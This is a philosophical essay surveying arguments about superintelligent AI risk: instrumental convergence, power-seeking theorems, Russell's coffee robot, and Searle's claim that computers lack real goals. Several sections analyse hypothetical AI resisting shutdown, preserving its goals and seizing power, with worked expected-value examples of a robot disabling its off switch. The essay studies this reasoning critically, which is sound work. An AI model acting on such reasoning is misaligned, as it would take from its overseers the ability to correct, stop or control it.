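Harris shares Pinker's premise that intelligence is information processing, but he thinks it should frighten us. Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk he gave at a TED conference in June 2016, challenged anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is coming to find a mistake in one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
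2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Human beings do not stand at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

Harris thinks the claim about information processing is barely an assumption, because machines already beat people at narrow tasks and the brain shows that mere atoms can think flexibly about many subjects. He needs only the engineering claim here, so he can leave Searle's objection aside.

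Harris expects the improvement to continue because intelligence is our most valuable resource. We want to cure Alzheimer's disease and understand the economy, and he thinks only something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid would stop us. He says the speed doesn't matter, because any progress at all will eventually get machines to the human level. But machines could improve forever without reaching it. If people score 100 on some scale and machines score 50, and machines gain 20 points this year, 10 next year, 5 the year after, and so on, they will never get past 90. Harris therefore has to make the stronger assumption that progress won't level off below the human level, though the ten years since his talk have given little sign of such a ceiling.

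Harris doesn't think human intelligence is the peak. He imagines a line with a chicken near one end, then ordinary people, then John von Neumann, and sees no reason why it should stop at von Neumann. Pinker would deny that such a line exists. But Harris also argues that speed alone would make machines surpass us. He says electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do 20,000 years of human-level work in a week.

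The arithmetic is right, since a million weeks is about 19,200 years. The doubtful step is inferring the speed of thinking from the speed of circuits. If a machine needs a million switching operations, one after another, to do what a nerve cell does in a single firing, it has no speed advantage. Research also involves waiting for experiments, as Pinker told Aaronson. Still, a machine that thought only 100 times faster than its makers would do about two years of thinking in a week, which would be enough for Harris's argument.

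All three assumptions are about ability. If they are true, people will eventually build machines far more capable than themselves, but the assumptions don't imply anything about what those machines will do. Harris partly concedes this when he describes a best case in which a superintelligence "behaves exactly as intended". The three assumptions still hold in that case, and his worries about it are political: mass unemployment, a few trillionaires, and rival governments going berserk at the rumour that somebody has built it.

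To conclude that a machine could destroy us, he adds a premise about goals. Once machines are much more competent than we are, he says, "the slightest divergence" between their goals and ours could be fatal. He compares us to ants. We don't hate ants, and we sometimes step over them on the pavement, but we wipe them out without a qualm when we want to put up a building.

The comparison assumes that the stronger party wants to build something. A very fast machine that only answered questions would also have goals unlike ours, but it would have no use for our land. Harris needs some reason to think that machines with many different goals would compete with us for the resources we depend on.

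### Turing, Good and the intelligence explosion

The fear that machines will take control is nearly as old as the computer. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler had imagined in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In a BBC talk the same year, Turing said that even if we could keep the machines subordinate by turning off the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

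Turing argues that machines will outstrip our thinking and therefore take control, but he doesn't explain why thinking better than people would lead a machine to seek power. He may have meant that people would hand over control because the machines made better decisions, in which case the machines wouldn't have to seek it.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could design one better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" (Harris borrows the phrase) would leave human intelligence far behind.

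Whether this would be an explosion depends on the pace. If the first redesign takes 12 months and each later one half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + ... months, so any number of redesigns will fit into two years. If every redesign takes 12 months, or if the improvements shrink as the easy ones run out, the result is ordinary progress.

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. This is a condition on the machine's goals, and Good left open whether the machine would meet it. An intelligence explosion would make the condition more urgent, because people would have little time to notice and correct a mistake. Harris thinks we would probably get only one chance. But gaining ability quickly gives a machine no more reason to turn on its makers than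 gaining it slowly.

### Why different goals might lead to the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to win at chess would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being turned off, he argued, because it can't win while it is off, and it would try to break into other machines because more computers would let it calculate further ahead.

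Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Keeping one's final goals unchanged is the least obvious of these. Suppose engineers plan to rewrite a paper-clip machine so that it reduces the number of paper clips. If they succeed, the world will probably contain fewer paper clips, so a machine that chooses its actions by the number of paper clips they lead to has a reason to stop them.

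Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that most of these goals are forms of power. A machine must be running to affect the world, and money, information and computing power all increase its ability to do so. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, hypothesizes that strategic, intelligent agents that plan in suitable ways will by default have incentives to gain and keep power, because power helps them pursue their objectives.

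This is the premise that Harris left out. It does not depend on hatred, rivalry or an evolutionary past, so Pinker's point that machines have no history of natural selection does not refute it. But it applies only to machines that choose actions for their effects on the world, which Pinker's iPhone does not do.

### The coffee robot

Russell reduces the argument to "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He defended it in October 2019 in an online debate with LeCun, who had just published the opinion piece *Don't Fear the Terminator* with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

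Russell's example is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of choosing step by step. An MDP has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another with given probabilities, and usually a reward for each state. In Russell's MDP, the agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a human has some chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best policy includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will switch the agent off.

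Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, failing is worth 0, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the human will switch the robot off on the way.

| What the robot does | Chance of coffee | Cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Disables the switch for free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disables the switch at a cost of 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

If the robot loses nothing by disabling the switch, it does better to disable it. If it loses 0.02 by doing so, perhaps in time and battery charge, it does better to leave the switch alone. In general, the robot does better to disable the switch when the loss from doing so is less than the chance of being switched off multiplied by the value of the task. So Russell's conclusion holds when disabling the switch involves no loss, but a small loss can overturn it.

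The effort of disabling the switch is unlikely to protect us for long, though. Some tasks, such as curing cancer, are worth more than a cup of coffee. If the task is worth 100 instead of 1, a 1 per cent chance of failure lowers its expected value by 1, so the robot gains by giving up 0.02 to remove that risk. A more capable robot would also find easier ways to disable the switch. Harris's assumptions about ability bear on the danger because greater ability makes it easier for a machine to take actions that its existing goals already favour.

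LeCun did not dispute the mathematics. His answer was similar to the one that Russell recounted to Pinker. *Fetch The Coffee!*, an online response to the debate, quotes LeCun as saying that only "ridiculously stupid" designers would give such a machine "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He also pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stay switched on.

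Both replies have some merit. Errands end, but some jobs, such as running a power grid, continue indefinitely. As for safeguards, suppose the designers subtract 5 from the reward if the robot presses the button. Pressing it now gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the robot can lock the kitchen door so that nobody reaches the switch, it gets the reward of 1 without the penalty. LeCun's safeguards have to cover every easy way of staying on, including those the designers didn't think of.

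Russell proposes making machines uncertain about what people want. Suppose the same robot puts a 90 per cent chance on the coffee being worth 1 and a 10 per cent chance on the trip doing harm worth −20, perhaps because a child is asleep in the corridor. It expects the human to switch it off if the trip would do harm, and not otherwise. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, while disabling it has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1. The robot now has a reason to keep the switch working, because the human may know something it doesn't. A commenter on *Fetch The Coffee!* objects that the designers must still decide how the robot weighs the possible meanings of a request, which may be about as hard as writing down the right goal.

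*Fetch The Coffee!* offers LeCun a better argument than the one he gave. It distinguishes two machines that are easy to confuse. One is a wheeled gadget with a cup holder, whose programmers decided in advance what "fetch" and "coffee" mean. It might injure someone, but it can't take over anything. The other can carry out requests that nobody trained it for, so it must work out for itself that the coffee should be liquid, that it shouldn't take a huge detour and that downloading a picture of a cup won't do. If general principles lead it to sensible answers on all of these, it would be odd if the same principles led it to conclude that killing someone on the way is fine. A general intelligence might therefore have some safeguards that nobody had to design.

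This is more plausible for language models, which learn a great deal about what people mean, than for the optimisers Russell had in mind. But a machine, like the confidence trickster, can understand what people mean and still pursue a different goal. One reply to *Fetch The Coffee!* imagines a machine whose real goal is to satisfy as many requests as possible. It fetches coffee impeccably upstairs while breeding creatures in the basement that only make easy requests.

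Another commenter compares LeCun to someone who learns that typing random characters into a certain computer will probably make it explode, and who answers that nobody would be dumb enough to type at random. A reply suggests that LeCun instead thinks almost anything is safe to type, and only a narrow range of dumb inputs would make it explode. The real disagreement seems to be about how many inputs are dangerous. Turner, a researcher who had been working on the mathematics, later complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants had argued past each other. He thought they should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, given what they believed about the machine's likely goals.

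### Counting the goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to replace intuitions about "most goals" with a theorem. To illustrate the theorem, suppose a machine must go left or right. Left leads to outcome A, where it stays for ever. Right leads to a junction from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there. The machine is patient, so only the final outcome matters to it.

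We don't know the machine's reward function. Suppose each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie to the right, so going right is best three times in four. If A is being switched off, three-quarters of these machines avoid it. With 1,000 outcomes to the right, only one machine in 1,001 would choose to be switched off.

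The theorem does not require the rewards to be independent. A machine that gets a reward of 10 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D goes left. These four numbers can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 lands on A in 6 of them and on B, C or D in the other 18, so the machine goes right in 18 of the 24 cases. The same count holds for any four different numbers. Turner and colleagues say that an action tends to be optimal if, for any starting rewards, at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the alternative. They prove that an action tends to be optimal when the options it leads to contain a copy of the alternative's options, under certain conditions on how the states connect.

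They define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s, γ) is the most total reward that the machine can collect starting from s. E means the average over the possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the machine is already in s and can do nothing about it, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (That this equals the three times in four above is a coincidence of the even spread.)

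Their own example is Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a state it can't leave, while a living player can still reach thousands of arrangements of the board. If we keep the rules of the game and replace the score with rewards for arbitrary arrangements, most of the resulting players still avoid the ghosts, because staying alive lets them reach more arrangements.

Turner and colleagues prove their theorem only for policies that are perfectly optimal in a finite environment that the machine can fully observe, and they note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated settings. They only conjecture that such machines would pile up resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They also acknowledge that designers don't choose reward functions at random, but think it may be hard to specify one that avoids bad power-seeking.

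### What the counting leaves out

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that Bostrom's thesis combines claims that need separate arguments. Power may well help with many goals, but agents with those goals won't necessarily pursue it, because they have several goals at once. For example, Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent may also pursue some power, as Thorstad does in hoping to be paid every month, without pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently.

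He applies the same test to the idea that a machine with the wrong goals is bound to be dangerous. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but nobody would need to fear it, so Harris's phrase "slightest divergence" is too strong. The danger comes from a machine that gives far too little weight to people's welfare, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs their welfare.

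Real systems have acquired strange goals. Thorstad mentions one that was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such cases depend on the systems being very simple. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its search for a cancer cure, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model can give the right answer to a question about tumours. The bank robbery example is about what an agent will do when a bad action would benefit it.

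Thorstad challenges the theorem itself by replacing the state of being switched off with Dreamland, a set of states that a machine can move between but never leave, and where it does nothing except, say, count sheep. If five such states replace A on the left in the small case above, the count becomes five to three in favour of going left, so five-eighths of the machines go to Dreamland. If we accept this result, we can make machines safe by giving them somewhere harmless to go. If we reject it because a clever machine would treat all those states as much the same, then we can't infer much from counting states in the original case either.

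A count of this kind could never show whether a machine will be "docile enough", in I. J. Good's phrase. The objection seems to me decisive against reading the fractions as forecasts of what real machines will do.

This problem doesn't affect the coffee argument, which doesn't depend on counting anything. A robot rewarded for delivering real coffee gains nothing from Dreamland, however many states Dreamland contains. But the coffee argument starts from a known goal, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

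Thorstad's other main objection is to the shuffling. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who would rob her. Such a man is conceivable, but Thorstad was never likely to become him, and adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes doesn't make him more likely to become a criminal. Likewise, we can't tell how likely training is to produce a reward function that favours avoiding shutdown by counting the shuffled ones that do.

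Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár had already tried to address this difficulty in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They count only the goals that are consistent with the rewards a machine received in training, and show that, under simplifying assumptions, the machine is still likely to avoid shutdown when a new situation gives it the choice. This is a better approach, but the result still depends on treating the machine's goal as if it were picked at random from those that training leaves open.

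In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis with decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. He imagined an agent called Sia whose desires are random and asked which choices would probably be rational for her. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping her desires as they are, and having more choices later. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the biases he did find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

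Two of these biases can conflict. In comments on a draft of the paper, Gallow explained that actions which leave more choices open later also tend to be less predictable, and said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given case. Suppose that in the small case rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a coin is tossed when the machine goes right. On heads it may choose between B and C, and on tails it gets D. The machine can still reach the same three outcomes, but the average value of going right falls from 3/4 to 7/12, and the chance that going right beats A falls with it, from 75 per cent to about 58.

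Gallow supports the item about keeping one's goals, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue against it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They say that an agent that drops a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has it afterwards. This seems right for an agent that simply changes its mind, but less convincing for the paper-clip machine whose engineers plan to rewrite it tomorrow, since stopping them is a means to the goal it has today.

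Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions a more basic part of the thesis, the idea that an action "promotes" a goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely, we need to know what the action is being compared with. Disabling the switch makes coffee more likely than ignoring the switch does, but perhaps not more likely than mending a leaky cup does. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither kind supports the dangerous version of convergence.

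### When power is worth the price

Tarsney gives the most useful defence of the thesis because he shows where it holds and where it fails. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises its expected reward and that we know almost nothing about its goals. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position that offers more. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, whatever its goals.

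Survival nearly fits this pattern. An agent that survives can usually do nothing, which is all it could do if someone had destroyed it, and it can do other things as well. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. (I. J. Good, of the intelligence explosion, proved a well-known theorem to this effect.)

But most real choices involve giving up one kind of power to gain another. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two positions, and there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a 1/3 chance. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the other three with a 1/6 chance.

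An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It should take the position that lets it rule out the bad outcome, which gives an expected value of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It should take the position that lets it make its favourite more likely, which gives an expected value of 1/2 instead of 1/3. No ranking of the two positions by power would predict both choices, so we need to know something about the agent's goals.

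The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Nothing is better for an agent that cares only about outcomes, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If a machine has a good chance of gaining that much power, most goals will give it a reason to try, unless it can already expect to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. If it is one of many agents of similar strength, seeking power is risky and rules out other options, such as a quiet private life, so the thesis may predict little about what it will do.

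One agent can have power without leaving others with less. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so obliging that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza. But people won't defer to a machine about whether they live or die, so on that question the machine can be sure of getting its way only if they can't stop it. Tarsney leaves open whether future machines will have goals that conflict with ours in this way. If they might, he adds, the exact probability hardly matters, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

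## The argument that computers have no goals of their own

Everyone in the dispute about power-seeking assumes that the machine has goals. Searle thinks that no computer has goals and that no program could give it any. His first argument for this view, published in 1980, is that a program cannot give its symbols meaning. His second, published in 1990, is that a machine's states are symbols only if somebody treats them as symbols.

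### The Chinese room

Searle presented the Chinese room in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines a program that answers questions in Chinese well enough to pass for a native speaker. He then imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with the program written out as a book of instructions in English. People outside hand in questions, which to him are only shapes. He does what the book says (if this squiggle follows that one, copy out the shape on page 412) and hands back the results. His answers are as good as the program's because he is running the program. Yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and nobody else is in the room. Searle concludes that a computer running the program doesn't understand Chinese either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

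SIUE's *Searle*, a set of philosophy notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, breaks the argument into steps, which come to this:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shapes.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their shapes is not enough to give them a meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

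The argument applies to goals because a desire, like a belief, is about something. Programmers may label one of a chess program's symbols "win", but in Searle's view the label means something only to them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's argument counts especially against the computational theory of mind. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle called human beings machines of a special biological kind and allowed that someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. He denies only that the program could be what makes it think. He argues that brains cause minds, so anything else that causes a mind must share the powers that let brains do so.

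The Chinese room argument also gives no reason to expect a computer to do any task badly, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's.

### The system and the robot

Critics who give the systems reply say that Searle only does the job of a processor, and that the whole system of man, book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which shape meant "hamburger".

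Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, gave a version of the systems reply that withstands this answer fairly well. In the room, Searle's brain has one causal organisation, and the marks on paper, which lead to one another according to the rules, have another. If minds arise from causal organisation, we should expect two minds, and Searle can report only on his own. The same could be true if both organisations were in one head, just as one computer can run two programs at once. So Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't rule out a second mind that understands it. This doesn't show that the second mind exists, and Chalmers admits that it is neither implausible nor obvious that minds arise in this way.

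*AI prediction case study 3* objects that the whole argument depends on strong appeals to intuition. The scale of the task is one reason to distrust intuitions about what Searle's system would or wouldn't understand. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion arithmetical operations for each word or part of a word it produces. Doing one operation a second without sleep, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to write a single word.

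Proponents of the robot reply agree that the room understands nothing, but they think this is because it is cut off from the world. If engineers put the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbol for "hamburger" would have some connection with real hamburgers. Searle, who imagines himself as the man in the room, answered that the camera would only send him more meaningless shapes, and that some of the shapes he sent out would move the robot's arm without his knowing it. But he again assumes that the robot understands only if the man inside it does.

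The Chinese room may be a poor test for goals in any case, because it concerns understanding language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a sophisticated robot might have the desires and beliefs of a dog without that understanding.

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argues that connecting symbols to the world is harder than the robot reply suggests. If the mind is a computer, its symbols either have meanings from the start or have to acquire them through operations that involve no meaning. In the first case, the meanings must be innate, because the computing needs them before it can begin and so can't produce them.

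Müller thinks a machine that starts with only meaningless symbols can't give them meaning through causal links with the world. The word "gold" has causal links with jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as with the metal. Following Putnam, he holds that the right link depends on the speaker's desire to refer to the metal, and that the machine has no such desire. He concludes that the computational theory implies that meaning is innate.

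He calls this a paradox of intentions. If he is right, a machine must already want something before it can mean anything, and computing alone will never give it a first desire. The argument assumes that only a desire can pick out the right link, which is doubtful. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan think that a history of selection can too. On this view, a signal in a frog's brain is about flies because frogs with that signal survived by catching flies. Training also keeps some of a network's internal states and discards others according to their results, though whether this is similar enough is debatable. The conclusion would not have worried Fodor, who thought that the symbols of thought have innate meanings.

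### A wall that runs a word processor

In his Chinese room argument, Searle took for granted that a computer manipulates symbols. By 1990 he thought he had conceded too much, and in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he denied that symbol manipulation is a physical fact about the computer.

Searle argues that computation is observer-relative, meaning that a process counts as computation only for someone who interprets it that way. Voltages in a computer count as 0s and 1s because engineers decided that they would. Engineers could have used water pipes or trained pigeons instead, because a computer only needs states that somebody can treat as symbols. A carburettor couldn't be made from pigeons because it has to have a certain physical effect.

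A single electronic component illustrates the point. Suppose its output voltage is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

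If high means 1, the component computes "and". If high means 0, it computes "or". We can't find out which by measuring the voltages.

Searle also drew a stranger conclusion from the textbook definition of computation. By that definition, he argued, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because the wall contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements matched the program's structure. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any program that the brain runs. He thought a stricter definition could probably block this result, but that an outside observer would still have to interpret the states as symbols.

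Putnam had already offered a proof of something similar. A simple automaton alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can give the name A to all the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes after 12:00, and the name B to those in the second, fourth and sixth. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

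Chalmers replied that a thing that matches one run of a program implements it only if it would also have gone through the right states had it started differently or received different inputs. Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on, off and on again during an evening, and somebody finds a matching sequence in a rock. If someone had opened a window that evening, the thermostat would have responded to the cold, but nothing in the rock would have changed to match.

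This condition alone was too weak. Chalmers found that any object containing a clock and a dial would implement every automaton that takes no inputs. Even with inputs, a device that records everything it receives could implement a complicated automaton merely by producing the same outputs. He therefore added that when a program's state has several parts, they must correspond to separate parts of the object, and these must affect one another as the program requires. Faking this structure for a program with just three parts would require an object to triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size, which is impossible for a wall.

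*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) answered with the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the same series of states as an automaton running a given program. This may matter for consciousness, since it would be odd if events that never happened affected what somebody feels. But to predict behaviour, we need to know what a system would have done if events had been different. A chess computer is hard to beat because, unlike a wall, it would have answered a different move with a different reply.

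Chalmers accepts that an object may implement several programs at once, as the component in the table does. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, thinks this is a serious problem for the claim that running the right program is enough for a mind, because it might imply that one system has several minds.

Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, rejects much of Searle's wording and keeps a more modest claim. A banknote is money only because a central bank once gave such notes that status, but it remains money when nobody is looking at it. Similarly, Preston argues, a device is a computer because somebody once assigned its voltages to 0 and 1. What it computes is then an objective fact, but one that depends on that past assignment as well as on physics.

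Preston's version seems right for the machines people build, but it is a claim about how we describe them. If we swapped the names of all the voltages in a missile's guidance system, the missile would still hit the same ship.

### From no mind to no danger

Searle turned these ideas into a prediction in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, an October 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. His reasoning was roughly this:

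1. A program does not give a computer consciousness, and without consciousness it has no beliefs, desires or motives.
2. If we are worried about a malicious superintelligence, the malice has to be real.
3. Without consciousness it can't be real.
4. So we need not fear that superintelligent computers will rise up and kill us "all by themselves".

Searle grants that an unconscious machine can fly a plane or win at chess, and he finds it easy to imagine somebody programming robots to kill every human they recognise. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine takes him to mean that computers, like fire or nuclear reactors, are dangerous only when people misuse them.

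Searle therefore considers two ways machines might kill people. Either the machine has a real motive, or a person has one and programs the machine accordingly. He leaves out the case that worries Bostrom, in which a machine does something that neither it nor any person wanted.

*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a 2015 reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a real example. In 2012, faulty code in Knight Capital's trading algorithms made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million, though the algorithms had no malice towards the firm and its programmers had no wish to ruin it.

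MIRI also points out that Bostrom addresses the question of real motives in a footnote to his book. He makes no assumption there about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". Unlike Searle, he thinks it could, but he says the question seems irrelevant to his concerns. Searle's review doesn't mention the footnote.

The two sides disagree most clearly about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Searle denies that it literally played chess. He argues that to play, Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing and that a knight was threatening his queen, while Deep Blue was conscious of nothing. MIRI asks us to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush us. We would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how effectively, and we would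 not care whether it met somebody's definition of a chess player.

Bostrom's machine is like Deep Blue, except that it can rearrange things in the world as well as pieces on a board. We can call the outcomes it promotes its "goals" or use another word. Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Taking this stance doesn't require the system to be conscious.

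Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes Searle's remark that if you don't get the inner processes right, the resulting behaviour "is irrelevant". Hibbard says this is backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. His complaint is fair when it comes to safety, but slightly unfair to Searle, who was writing about the project of building an artificial brain, where good behaviour might be poor evidence of a mind. Hibbard mentions machines that modify whatever approves of their actions, possibly including people. He also expects people to be careless with superintelligent machines while using them to compete with one another, so misuse and accident may not be separate dangers.

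Searle could repair the argument by claiming that a machine needs consciousness to plan well. An unconscious machine would then be too incompetent to take over anything. MIRI concedes that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. But Searle can't easily make this claim, because his Chinese room argument assumes a system that performs perfectly without understanding anything.

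Searle also thinks it obvious that a computer can simulate the operations of the brain. He often compares this to simulating the weather, and a simulated storm makes nobody wet. But suppose a computer simulates a tyrant's brain well enough to produce the orders the tyrant would give, and somebody connects it to an army of drones. The drones will carry out the orders whether or not there is a real motive behind them. Since Searle accepts that such a simulation is possible, he can't use the absence of a mind to predict that the computer won't produce the orders.

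In an exchange of letters that The New York Review of Books printed after Searle's review, Floridi agreed with Searle that today's digital systems can't think or know, and said they are no cleverer than a toaster. But he disagrees with Searle about what matters, and considers it more pressing to ask what these systems can achieve in surroundings that people increasingly adapt to suit them.

Searle replied that all information depends on conscious minds, including the information in books and temperature gauges. If so, the slogan that intelligence is information processing explains the mind in terms of something that already requires a mind. Floridi prefers to call information relational, in the way that food is. Whether something is food depends on who is eating it, but sand is never food. A thermostat fits his description quite well. Its reading means something only to people, but it switches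 the heating on even when nobody is home.

### Blame, malice and explanation

If Searle is right, the phrase "malicious AI" is misleading, and so is any account in which a machine resents its makers. People who fear AI can accept this without giving up their case, because Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on machines feeling resentment.

The argument also matters for responsibility. A machine with no intentions can't be guilty of anything, so its makers and owners can't shift the blame onto it. They also can't excuse themselves by saying they intended no harm, because people can be responsible for harm they negligently allow. If a firm's trading program wrecked a market, we would look at who wrote it, who tested it and who left it running.

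Whether a machine is conscious also matters for the machine's welfare. As MIRI notes, we can predict what a bear is likely to do without knowing whether it is conscious, but the answer affects how we should treat it.

Searle also has a good account of how we explain behaviour by citing a program. He compares saying that a computer did something because it was running a particular text editor to saying that a book begins with a passage about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. Both explanations work because we know that somebody wrote the program or the book with certain intentions.

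The argument that computers have no goals of their own fits a text editor better than a language model. Developers of a language model choose the data and the measure of success, and training then adjusts billions of numbers that no person wrote. We can still trace the model back to people's intentions, but we can predict much less of its behavior from them. For example, a user can't find out why a model gave a strange answer by asking the developers what they intended.

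### Goals that belong to living things

Searle calls consciousness a biological phenomenon, but his two arguments don't explain why biology is so important. Some biologists and philosophers answer that living things have to keep making and repairing themselves, a process called autopoiesis, or they will cease to exist. A bacterium that runs out of sugar will die, so sugar matters to the bacterium itself, whereas a thermostat loses nothing if it fails to keep a room at 20 degrees.

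Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, uses this difference to separate agents from tools. An agent acts on its own behalf, using its own energy, for purposes that mainly concern its own survival or that of its kind. A tool has only the intelligence of whoever designed or uses it. A robot with arms and cameras is still a tool unless it depends on its surroundings as an organism does, so Bruiger requires more than the robot reply offers.

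He denies that present machines have goals of their own, but he doesn't deny that they can behave as if they did. He even says that we can regard intelligence and cognition in purely behavioural terms. A powerful tool could therefore be unsafe even if his account is correct.

*Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), by the biologist Johannes Jaeger and four colleagues, claims that agency and cognition are fundamentally not computational. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, but nobody has defined an organism's problems for it, so it must first work out what is relevant. An animal on a hillside, for example, could attend to countless things, from the angle of every blade of grass to the smell of a fox. Jaeger and colleagues argue that formal rules cannot completely capture the ability to pick out what matters, and that all organisms, even bacteria, have this ability because of the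 way they maintain themselves.

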